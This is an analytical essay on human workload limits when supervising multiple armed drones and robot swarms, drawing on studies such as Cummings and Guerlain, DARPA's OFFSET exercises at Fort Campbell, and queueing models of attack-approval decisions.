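If each request takes ten seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds at 50 percent utilization, 23 at 70 percent, 40 at 80 percent and 90 at 90 percent. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, with no abrupt change at 70 percent, so the choice of a utilization limit depends on how much delay someone is willing to accept. A computer that took as long as a person over each request would have the same queue, so the formula alone is not evidence that people make worse decisions when they are busy.

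The best-known evidence on human operators comes from a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles that could be retargeted in flight. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel, who each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Cummings describes the two screens in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a timeline for each missile. The other had a chat window and a table of the missiles available for retargeting, with their options. Participants redirected missiles to new targets according to set rules and orders from superiors, and answered questions that arrived by chat, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time.

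With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Performance also dropped significantly when operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that this threshold might apply to other systems and help decide how many operators a mission needs. Lee and colleagues report that the same threshold appeared in a 2010 experiment in which people supervised several drones with the help of planning software.

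The experimenters set how many missiles each person supervised but could not control how busy that person was. Slow or confused operators take longer over every task, which both raises their utilization and lowers their scores, so differences between people could explain part of the link between high utilization and poor performance. The task was also narrower than supervising armed drones. Participants matched missiles to targets on a map and did not have to judge from a video feed whether something was a lawful target. That kind of judgment might start to fail at a quite different level of utilization.

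Operators can also be busy with low-priority tasks. Cummings reports that participants were told repeatedly that chat was their lowest priority, yet many kept answering questions while a missile urgently needed a new target. Those who were still chatting ten seconds after such an alert tended to have lower overall scores. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and Cummings looked for it only after noticing the behavior, so it should be tested separately. In a log of busy time, answering chat questions would look the same as redirecting a missile.

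An average utilization of 70 percent over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work followed by 6 of rest, or two rounds of 7 minutes of work and 3 of rest. Lee and colleagues studied how errors vary within such cycles. In their experiment, 28 people with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Breaks lasted from 7.5 to 30 seconds, and longer breaks came with longer stretches of work, so that every cycle averaged about 90 percent utilization. Utilization, counted from the start of each break, was low at first and then rose. Errors rose linearly with it, from about 28 percent of decisions at one-third utilization to 36 percent at nine-tenths, with no sudden change near 70 percent. Errors did not build up from one cycle to the next.

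This doesn't refute the threshold. Every session averaged about 90 percent utilization, so Lee and colleagues never compared a quiet session with a busy one, and within a cycle, higher utilization also meant a longer time since the last break. But their question matters for anyone drafting a limit, because a rule that allowed 70 percent utilization averaged over an hour would permit 42 minutes of nonstop work, which could include every attack of the mission.

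The number of aircraft that a 70 percent limit allows also depends on what counts as work. Saephan and Sadler modeled the radio calls one pilot would make for a fleet of air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. They took the call length, about 14 seconds, from an earlier simulation with 12 licensed pilots. In the model, calls kept the pilot busy 28 percent of the time with 4 aircraft, 68 percent with 10 and 80 percent with 12, so a 70 percent limit would allow 10.

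But in the earlier simulation, pilots who handled 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale, and mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with 4. The model counts only time on the radio, not time spent watching the aircraft. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot went from call to call for 11 and a half minutes without a pause. Saephan and Sadler doubt that the usual thresholds apply to this kind of work, and suggest that the right range may differ between applications.

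### Too little to do

Operators can also perform worse when their workload is too low. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research for a lower limit of 40 percent. An operator of highly automated drones could easily fall below that on a long patrol.

Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise a group of simulated vehicles for four hours. Software did most of the planning, and the mission needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted, but that did not always hurt their results. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 percent lower than the best, because this person returned to the screen at intervals and gave the software just enough help. In related research at MIT, operators with little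 to do made themselves considerably busier than the mission required.

Checking in at intervals works if problems can wait for the next check, but under management by exception, an attack may happen before then. Without an alarm, an operator who glanced at the screen every five minutes would catch only about one in ten of the 30-second veto windows in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. With an alarm, the operator would look in time but might know nothing about the preceding five minutes.

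Even one operator per drone can be too many. When Porat and colleagues had two operators share two aircraft, the operators described the mission as calm to the point of boredom. Operators who controlled both aircraft alone found the work challenging but not overwhelming, and missed about as many vehicles as the pairs did. The pairs also reported the same vehicle more than once in 15 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for operators working alone, because they were not fully aware of what their partners were doing.

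An upper limit on utilization would not address the risk of operator boredom. A lower limit would be hard to enforce, since a commander could meet it by assigning pointless tasks. Shorter shifts might help a bored operator more than changing the number of drones. An armed patrol that has been dull for hours can also overload the operator within seconds, when several drones find possible targets at once and the operator has to switch quickly among them.

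### Moving attention from one drone to another

*Switching cost* is the time and accuracy a person loses when moving attention from one task or platform to another. Suppose an operator is steering drone A around a building when drone B requests permission to attack a vehicle. The operator has to notice the request, leave drone A, work out what is happening around drone B, and act. On returning to drone A, the operator has to work out what is happening there before steering it again.

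Monk, Rorie and colleagues measured parts of this process in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. In a NASA simulation, 15 active-duty drone pilots each flew one, three and five Reapers on surveillance missions. The main display showed the air traffic around one Reaper at a time, and an alert sounded if any Reaper risked coming too close to another aircraft.

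Pilots easily noticed a single alert. When two sounded together, pilots sometimes didn't notice the second until the danger grew and set off another alarm. Problems that make no sound are even easier to miss, and they accounted for most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Next, the operator has to leave the first task. The pilots in Monk and colleagues' study usually finished with the aircraft on their display before turning to the other one. They took about 30 seconds to respond to the second of two simultaneous alerts, compared with 15 seconds when the same kind of alert came alone. Breaking off halfway is quicker but can be dangerous. Cummings gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew that air traffic control interrupted during a checklist in 1987. The crew never finished the checklist, tried to take off with the flaps set wrongly, and crashed, killing 154 passengers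 and crew. Cummings also cites research in which just considering whether to switch made people slower and less accurate.

The operator then has to work out where the other drone is, what it was doing, and what has changed since the last look. This added only two or three seconds to the time Monk and colleagues' pilots took to respond to a single alert. They needed little more than the positions and courses of a few aircraft, and colored bands on the display marked which directions to avoid. Someone deciding on drone B's attack may need to know who got into the vehicle ten minutes ago, and colored bands can't tell that to an operator who wasn't watching. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) warns that interruptions make people slower and more likely to make mistakes, and that the consequences can be especially serious in military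 command, where time is short and lives are at stake.

Acting on the alert went well. Pilots kept a safe distance from other traffic in 99 percent of conflicts. What suffered was the return to unfinished business, as the averages show:

| Aircraft per pilot | Time off course after avoiding traffic | Extra time circling after a task was complete | Missions completed in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
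| 1 | 46 seconds | 16 seconds | 2.9 |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 76 seconds | 9.3 |
| 5 | 70 seconds | 214 seconds | 12.7 |

No alarm sounded when a conflict was over or when an aircraft had circled long enough, so pilots had to remember on their own, and they took longer to do so with more aircraft. They still completed the most missions with five aircraft, although they said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

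Whether a task comes with an alarm matters a great deal for armed drones. A request to approve an attack would come with an alert, but a family walking into the street after the approval would not trigger one unless the software recognized them. If armed missions follow the same pattern, a military that assigned more drones to each operator could find that operators answered requests almost as fast as before but were slower to notice a reason to call an attack off. A test that timed only their answers would not detect this decline.

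Capping the number of drones might not make each switch easier. Squire and Parasuraman (2010), in *Effects of Automation and Task Load on Task Switching*, had people supervise four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People were slower when they changed to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same one. This delay was no longer with eight robots than with four, but it was longer when the robots were more automated. Fewer robots may therefore mean fewer switches without making each one quicker. More automation may also mean fewer switches, but an operator who has had less to do with the robots may need longer to catch up. The robots carried no weapons, and people switched between kinds of action, which is not quite the same as moving from one video feed to another.

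Short delays add up when an operator switches often. Saephan and Sadler assume in their model that the pilot moves from one call to the next instantly, which they admit is unrealistic. If the pilot needed five seconds before each call to find the right aircraft and see where it is, ten aircraft would keep the pilot busy 92 percent of the time instead of 68, at the model's rate of calls. A 70 percent limit would then allow seven aircraft instead of ten. An armed force that left switching out of its calculations could therefore calculate that it met the limit while its operators were badly overloaded.

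In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a study for the US Naval Special Warfare Command, McGuire and Monarrez (2021) observed six operators of the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The operators dealt with simulated emergencies in which four aircraft had engine failures, climbed out of control or developed other serious faults. Five of the six violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft. Operators also left drones in airspace they had no clearance for and misdiagnosed or missed faults, and some drones collided.

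The operators said they found it hard to deal with two or more faults at once and to avoid tunnel vision, in which a person focuses so completely on one problem that he or she misses others. Their pupils also widened when they controlled more than one aircraft, a sign of greater mental effort. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

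Six operators is a small sample, and simulations with a serious fault on every aircraft are much harsher than an ordinary patrol. The simulations are still a reasonable stand-in for combat, because an enemy who jams or shoots at a group of drones causes several emergencies at once. The ScanEagle operators had to handle each emergency themselves. Software that could bring a damaged drone home would spare them some of that work, but they would still need to know which drone had left and what it had been watching.

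### When the number of drones changes during a mission

A cap might require a commander to move drones from an overloaded operator to someone else. Losses and reinforcements also change how many drones an operator supervises. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect people in an online study of 34 participants. Each watched a series of seven-second clips in which between 4 and 24 drones in four colors moved across the screen. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. Participants reported its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

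For 16 of the participants, the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two between clips. After a small decrease, they generally rated their workload as high as, or higher than, when the number had not changed. For example, eight drones could feel harder after ten than after eight. Small increases had the opposite effect, and accuracy hardly changed in either case. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering load "workload residue." The other 18 participants saw changes of up to 16 drones. Changes of four produced much the same pattern, though less clearly after decreases, but changes of eight or more did not. Accuracy now fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large enough change shocks people into a mental reset.

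Habit is a simpler possible explanation for the small changes. Someone who has just rated ten drones as a 5 may stay near 5 when rating eight. That would raise ratings after a decrease and lower them after an increase, as Hunt and colleagues found, even if no strain carried over from one clip to the next. It would also explain why accuracy hardly changed. If strain did carry over, the experiment tracked it for only a few seconds, so a commander can't learn from the experiment whether an operator who hands over two drones will need a minute or an hour to recover.

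Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and using large changes to clear the residue. A large increase would be risky in an armed mission, since that is when participants became less accurate. The clips also left out the demands of handing a drone over to another operator.

A laboratory task like this can isolate one cause. Hunt and colleagues could show the same number of drones after a smaller, equal or larger group, which no commander could arrange in battle. If people lose track of moving dots in a quiet room, there is good reason to expect that soldiers will lose track of drones under fire, unless software does the tracking, as it often will. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that machines can do most monitoring and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems, neither of which the study's participants did.

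The clips cannot be used to set the number for a cap. Soldiers might manage more drones than the participants did, because they would have trained for weeks on their own equipment, while the participants were members of the public who had watched a five-minute instructional video. But soldiers would also be tired, frightened and facing an enemy who hides and uses decoys, so they might manage fewer. A color-guessing task cannot show which would matter more. Exercises with real drones are more realistic. In OFFSET, an American military research program, researchers estimated the workload of people who commanded whole swarms at training sites.

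## Commanding a swarm as a group

An OFFSET commander could pick a building on a three-dimensional map, order the swarm to watch it, and let software choose the drones. Giving the order took about the same few hand movements for five drones as for fifty. Fan-out assumes that an operator attends to machines one at a time, so it can greatly underestimate how many drones one person can command this way. But giving orders to the group is only part of an armed-drone operator's work, and some of the other work still grows with the number of drones.

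### How effort grows with the number of drones

Computer scientists classify algorithms by how fast the work increases with the size of the problem. In 2013 Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh applied this idea to people who control robots. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes his three classes, which differ in how the operator's effort changes with *n*, the number of robots.

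An operator's effort can stay constant as drones are added to the swarm, which is written O(1). For example, an operator can send armed drones to search a valley by outlining it on a map, which takes as long for a hundred drones as for ten. This works only if the drones can divide up the valley and avoid collisions by themselves.

An operator's effort can grow in proportion to the number of robots, written O(*n*). Kolling and colleagues give the example of an operator who has to authenticate each weapon release in turn.

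The operator's effort can also grow faster than the number of robots, written O(>*n*), when the robots' tasks depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them. The standard example is a person steering several robots as they push a box. Each push turns the box, which changes what the other robots have to do. An armed equivalent would be an operator timing an attack by hand so that several drones reach an air-defense vehicle together from different directions. If one drone were delayed, the operator would have to adjust all the others.

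To illustrate how much these classes differ, suppose it takes a minute to outline the valley, 30 seconds to approve an attack, and two seconds to check whether one pair of drones might collide.

| Task | 10 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the search area | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Approve one attack per drone | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Check every pair of drones by hand | 1.5 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |

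One mission can include all three tasks. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, point out that a single team of robots may need many different types of human interaction. If *a* is the time for group orders, *b* the time per approval and *c* the time per pair, the operator's total effort is:

effort = *a* + *bn* + *cn*(*n* − 1) / 2

Software that prevents collisions removes the last term, which is the largest one for a big swarm. A mission with a hundred drones then takes 51 minutes of the operator's time, and approvals account for 50 of them. So even if one order launches all hundred drones, the limit depends on how fast a person can make attack decisions. The operator could instead approve a zone or a kind of target for the whole group at once, as in one reading of the Ukrainian trench mission. Approval would then take the same effort for any number of drones,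 but nobody would judge each target.

Commanders also split swarms into groups. Kolling and colleagues expect the operator's effort to grow at least as fast as the number of groups. An operator with a hundred drones in five groups has five things to look after, and fan-out can then estimate how many groups one person can handle. If the groups interfere with each other, for example because one has to cross another's search area, effort grows faster than the number of groups.

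### Whether the effort really stays constant

Experiments have given mixed results on whether larger swarms increase an operator's workload. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites one study in which more drones raised perceived workload. In another, people directed foraging robots, and neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with the size of the swarm. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) cites evidence that mental load grows with both the size of the swarm and the complexity of its surroundings, and argues for commands that an operator could give unchanged to a swarm of any size.

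Researchers sometimes assume, without testing it, that commanding a larger swarm takes no more effort. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), a person moves a virtual fluid by hand, and the fluid carries the robots along. The designers expect the effort to stay the same for any number of robots, but they acknowledge that their work does not show this. They used 16 robots in the technical evaluation and never varied the number.

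In the user study in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people reported less workload when they used ready-made movements that acted on the whole swarm than when they steered directly. But swarms that held together only loosely broke into smaller groups, and participants asked for a way to take manual control when that happened. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) describes the same trade-off, in which a few commands can direct a large swarm but the operator loses fine control over individual robots. An operator of armed drones would need that control to turn one drone away from a passer-by while the others carried on.

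Even if commanding more drones takes no extra effort, checking their results may. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns one sentence, such as a request to check for house fires, into routes for up to five simulated drones. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. But a typical mission also sent back 37 images for a person to check, and in wildfire searches only 57 percent of the images typically showed the fire. At that rate, about 16 of the 37 would be false alarms. No people took part, so the study did not test how well an operator would sort the images. With armed drones, each false alarm could be a proposal to attack the wrong target.

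A mistake in a group order can also affect every drone at once. In an early prototype of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, a language model rescaled the map coordinates without notice, which shifted every route. The designers then used fixed software for that step instead.

### What the operator can predict and correct

When an operator gives a swarm a group order, the drones divide the tasks among themselves. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes four ways they can do this. The method affects human control because it determines how much the operator can know beforehand and change afterward. Suppose twenty armed drones are searching a valley for a missile launcher.

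Under *centralized control*, one leader, which may be a computer on the ground, gives each drone its task. The operator can read the plan before the drones move, see which drone is due to attack, and change the assignment in one place. Verbruggen notes that such swarms are easier to plan for, but slow to pass on commands and vulnerable to the loss of the leader. If an enemy destroys or jams the leader, the operator may no longer be able to correct anything.

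*Hierarchical coordination* adds layers of command. The leader might assign a quarter of the valley to each of four subordinate drones, which would each direct four others. The operator can predict which group will search which quarter, but knows less about any single drone. Status reports and corrections take time to pass through the layers, so an order to call off an attack could arrive too late.

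Drones that use *coordination by consensus* make decisions by voting or holding an auction. When one of them spots the launcher, the drone that is closest and has enough battery might win the right to attack. The operator can know the rules of the auction but not which drone will win, and can correct the outcome by changing the rules or excluding a target. According to Verbruggen, people cannot easily see an agreement forming, so they find it hard to judge the swarm's progress.

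In *emergent coordination*, each drone reacts to its neighbors, as birds do in a flock, and a pattern forms without a plan. It is hard to work out which individual rules will produce which group pattern. Engineers can test every drone separately and still not know how the swarm will act, and they have trouble reproducing errors. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might even be difficult to abort a mission once such a swarm starts to act dangerously, but does not regard the testing problem as insoluble.

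Operators have four main ways to steer a swarm. They can switch it from one prepared behavior to another, change a setting such as the minimum distance between drones, steer one drone that the others follow, or place virtual markers that attract or repel drones. Only the first method sets the group's behavior directly. The other three depend on the swarm responding as expected to the new setting, the lead drone or the markers. Verbruggen thinks armed forces will mostly use "playbooks" of prepared behaviors, but warns that these reflect their designers' intentions. In a situation the designers did not foresee, the operator may have no suitable behavior to choose.

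A correction can also fail because it comes at the wrong time. A single drone usually does worse the longer an operator ignores it, but a swarm may need to be left alone after an order while its members settle into place. Kolling and colleagues call this *neglect benevolence*. In one target-search experiment they describe, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust first. Badly timed commands can also break a swarm apart. An anxious operator who keeps correcting an armed swarm could therefore make it less predictable. Designers could avoid this problem for an order to stop attacking by having each drone obey it immediately, without coordinating with the others.

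When Verbruggen wrote, researchers had tested most swarms only in simulators and laboratories. Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away, but Ukrainian units were using small ones by 2025. The difficulties with prediction do not depend on that mistaken forecast. Verbruggen also raises a question of fairness, because armed forces should hold operators accountable for what a swarm does, yet an operator may struggle to control it.

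### Two commanders and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the last exercise of its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program in November 2021, in a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people who commanded one of the two swarms there, a mix of small ground robots and multirotor drones. All three belonged to the organizations that had built the swarm.

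The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in stages, and the commander launched the stages one by one. The commander could also choose a tactic from a menu, such as watching a building. A central computer picked suitable vehicles near the target, and each vehicle planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. Because the computer usually assigned the tasks, the exercise is much better evidence about centralized swarms than about emergent ones.

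Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm calculated a workload score from the previous half-minute or so of data. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Adams and colleagues measured twelve shifts this way. Four took place in a hotel conference room because of rain, with only simulated vehicles.

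Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload. That is 3.1 percent, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (The 3.2 percent in the paper matches 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates.) Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and underload in none. Six of the shifts show how little the share of overload had to do with the number of vehicles:

| Shift in November 2021 | Real vehicles available | Simulated vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
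|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 14th, 08:00 | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest share came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles. The other commander then took over a swarm of the same size and had no overload. The comparison is rough because the commanders differed and the sensors did not always work. But a cap on the number of vehicles would have allowed that shift and forbidden the much calmer one on the 14th.

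The shift on the 16th was the hardest. Distinguished visitors were watching, and the team wanted to launch all 91 real vehicles at once. Before the shift began, the commander rated the stress at the top of the scale. In the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 estimates (16 percent) showed overload. The score peaked while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled by the mock enemy. The longest spell of overload in that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

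In both cases, much of the work was finding out what had happened to the swarm. The commander could launch dozens of vehicles with one order, but still had to find out where they all were half an hour later. Cummings and Mitchell similarly found that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues, although the OFFSET commander knew something was wrong and was looking for it.

The longest spell in any shift, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came on the 17th. The radio network kept failing, the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and the system was not carrying out the orders the commander was trying to issue. A workload limit would have to allow for such failures.

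The commanders' accounts fit Lewis's classes well. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to select each one by hand. Selection had taken the same effort for any number of vehicles, but now the effort grew with each one. In one shift the commander had to pick simulated drones out of a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion the team kept giving orders while position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind."

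### How far the workload scores can be trusted

The scores covered cognitive, physical, speech, auditory and visual workload. The headset did not allow for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average for the visual part, taken from a model of a different task in which one person supervised a single aircraft. The score therefore would not have risen if a commander had too much to look at. This is a serious gap, because they expected vision to be one of the main contributors to workload. The noise meter also broke down in every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average.

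Other errors pushed the scores up. Stress and fatigue raise the heart and breathing rates, which the algorithm could count as physical work. On the 16th it sometimes reported physical overload in a commander who was not moving enough to cause it. The commanders generally rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. So the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3.1 percent. The figure is also less precise than the number of estimates suggests, because successive estimates share most of their data and all of them come from two people.

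The title's figure of 100 also needs qualifying. After the visitors left on the 16th, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, at most 30 of them simulated. But a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so fewer may have been moving at any one time. On the 17th, one commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all were simulated, and simulated vehicles never got stuck.

The largest swarm had two commanders, so it doesn't show how many vehicles one person can command. On the afternoon of the 18th, the team had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, and the commanders worked side by side, each responsible for half of the team's area. They sent out 110 different vehicles, or 55 per commander. Adams and colleagues measured only one commander, who showed no overload and said that sharing had lowered the workload. The other said that sharing had raised it, because they had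 to talk to each other and work out who had caused what near the boundary.

### Who else was working

In most shifts, only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many other people helped run it. Team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the mock enemy had disabled. The experimenter relayed radio messages. Another team member often told the commander which plan or tactic to launch. Both commanders said these conversations added to their workload, though one did not think the effect was large. A ratio of 1:100 omits all these supporting roles, so it is a poor estimate of how many people an army would need.

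The second team at Fort Campbell, led by the defense company Northrop Grumman, divided the work more openly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one operator controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator sketched areas and routes on a map, and in one example used nine tactics to send out every available vehicle. But a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the vehicles and the network, and an operations officer ran a field crew of eight or nine. The team chose these roles by finding out how much one person could handle without being overloaded.

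The engineer could also command individual vehicles when the operator asked for help. Under the definition of the ratio used here, there were therefore two operators for 174 vehicles, or 1:87, and the ratio is 1:58 if the commander counts as well. The swarm did mostly reconnaissance, because the ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. Taranta and colleagues judged that the operator stayed sufficiently aware of the situation, but left a full user study for later. Their exercise therefore supports the claim that one person can give orders to more than 150 vehicles, but it provides little evidence about the workload.

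### The case for "yes"

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. The commanders' workload was normal in about 97 percent of the estimates, and Adams told Oregon State University that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time." The workload scores generally rose when the commander had more to do, which suggests that they reflected real changes in workload. The commanders completed their missions despite cold, gusts of up to 32 miles per hour and repeated network failures, conditions that laboratory studies cannot reproduce. In earlier exercises, trained commanders had run swarms for up to three hours at a time.

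Much of the overload came from drones blocking each other's way, unreliable radio links and software crashes. Engineers can reduce all of these problems, and five years of progress in autonomy have probably helped. A commander with the same number of vehicles today might be less overloaded.

This is good evidence that a well-trained person can launch and redirect about a hundred largely autonomous vehicles, but it doesn't establish that the same person could supervise a hundred attacks. A few minutes of overload is a small part of a three-hour shift, but a drone can attack in seconds. If the swarm had operated under management by exception with the 30-second veto windows from Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, eight windows could have passed in succession during the longest period of overload. Adams and colleagues analyzed the commanders' workload but did not test whether their decisions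 got worse when they were overloaded.

The commanders also had no lethal decisions to make. Printed square codes stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and intelligence. A drone's camera read the code, and software looked up what it meant, so nobody had to judge whether a person was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Vehicles with the right simulated weapon "neutralized" an enemy by coming close enough to exchange a Bluetooth signal. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with less certain identification could raise the commander's workload.

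The commanders did not use live video to check targets either. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it little help outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and drones often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no connection at all. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to add to the workload. A commander who had to look at each target before approving an attack would need a feed every time.

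## How many attack decisions one person can make

Moving drones and judging attacks are separate jobs, and someone who can move a hundred drones may be able to judge attacks for only a few. Colonel Brandon Baker, the US Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, separates the two jobs in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He wants one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones that operate largely by themselves, with a human still deciding on airstrikes.

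### Counting the judgments

Suppose software flags possible targets, and the operator examines each one before deciding whether to attack. The share of time the operator spends on these decisions is:

utilization = drones × candidate targets per drone per hour × seconds per judgment ÷ 3,600

With twenty drones, two candidates per drone per hour and 90 seconds per judgment, the operator has 40 judgments to make, which take the whole hour. The commonly cited limit of 70 percent of the operator's time would allow fourteen drones. If rerouting drones and answering messages took up another 20 percent, the same limit would allow ten.

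These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table shows the most drones that one operator could have at 70 percent utilization, with no other work to do:

| Seconds per judgment | 2 candidates per drone per hour | 10 candidates per drone per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 25 |
| 30 | 42 | 8 |
| 90 | 14 | 2 |
| 300 | 4 | 0 |

The zero means that even one drone would keep the operator busy 83 percent of the time. An operator with 200 drones and two candidates per drone per hour would have 6.3 seconds for each judgment. If only 40 of the 200 carried weapons and looked for targets, the operator would have about half a minute.

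How long a judgment should take depends on the target. A tank in an open field may need only a glance, while a pickup truck in a town may need several minutes of watching. The operator also needs time to switch to the right drone. Recognizing the object is only part of the decision, because rules of engagement define "who, what and when" a crew may attack, according to a US Air Force major quoted by MilitarySpot. Air Force Reserve Command says crews of the large American Predator and Reaper drones get special training in those rules and in the commander's intent for a particular strike.

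The number of candidates depends partly on the software. If its designers set it to flag only objects it identifies with fairly high confidence, the operator will have fewer false alarms to reject, but the drones will miss more real targets. Designers could also have the software refer only doubtful cases to the operator and attack the rest automatically. Both changes would reduce utilization under the same formula, but with the second, nobody would judge the targets attacked automatically.

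Even an operator who stays within the 70 percent limit can be slow to answer. In the simplest queueing model, an operator with fourteen drones would take an average of three and a half minutes to start on each decision. With the 90 seconds of judgment, the total would be five minutes, in which a truck driving at 30 kilometers per hour covers 2.5 kilometers. With seven drones, the total would be about two minutes and twenty seconds. A force that hunts moving vehicles might therefore need a much lower limit than one that attacks parked ones.

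### When the targets come all at once

Suppose ten drones reach ten targets within the same two minutes, and each target again takes 90 seconds to judge. The operator has 900 seconds of work to do in 120 seconds and can finish judging only one target in time. Yet if nothing else happens that hour, utilization is only 25 percent, well below a 70 percent limit.

More people would help, but making ten 90-second judgments within two minutes would take ten people, because nobody can complete two in that time. Dividing the 900 seconds of work by 120 gives 7.5, which wrongly suggests that eight people would be enough.

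Drones that can circle could wait their turn, and a single operator would finish judging the tenth target after 15 minutes. But a commander may want the drones to arrive together, because air defenses can shoot at only so many at once. Spreading out the attack would give the defenders time to shoot the drones down one by one. The conflict between judging every target and attacking all at once is therefore partly tactical, and better software for moving drones won't remove it.

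Sometimes a burst is less demanding. If five of the ten drones are attacking the same missile launcher, one judgment may cover all five. In that case the operator should count targets rather than drones, and the software has to recognize that the five drones are attacking the same launcher.

### What the operator judges

What happens to the other nine targets depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | What the person judges | If the person runs out of time |
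|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Each proposed target | The drone does not attack |
| Management by exception | As much about each target as the veto period allows | The drone attacks |
| One approval for many engagements | The area, the kind of target and the period | The drones attack anything that fits, as already approved |

Under management by consent, attacks do not go ahead if the operator is too overloaded to approve them. This protects people the software has mistaken for targets, but can also endanger soldiers who were counting on the drones. A commander who sees nine of ten attacks fail because the operator did not answer will be under pressure to demand faster approvals or change the procedure.

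Under management by exception, even one target can be too many for an operator to judge in time. With the 30-second veto period that Cummings and Mitchell used, an operator who needs 90 seconds to judge a target has to either veto on suspicion or let the attack go ahead before reaching a judgment. A longer veto period would solve this for a single target, but not for ten at once.

An operator might give a single approval for many attacks, such as attacks on any armored vehicle in a valley for the next half hour. The operator can spend an hour carefully considering that approval, but is only judging whether everything that fits the description would be a legitimate target. Software then classifies each object as fitting the description or not. If it mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armored vehicle, the drone will attack the farmer even though the operator's judgment may have been sound.

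### Whether people check what they approve

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested people supervising one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, and studied how the reliability of the software's advice affected people. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, management by consent produced the best performance scores and situation awareness ratings, and the most trust, with up to four drones. When the software became less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but people trusted the system more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

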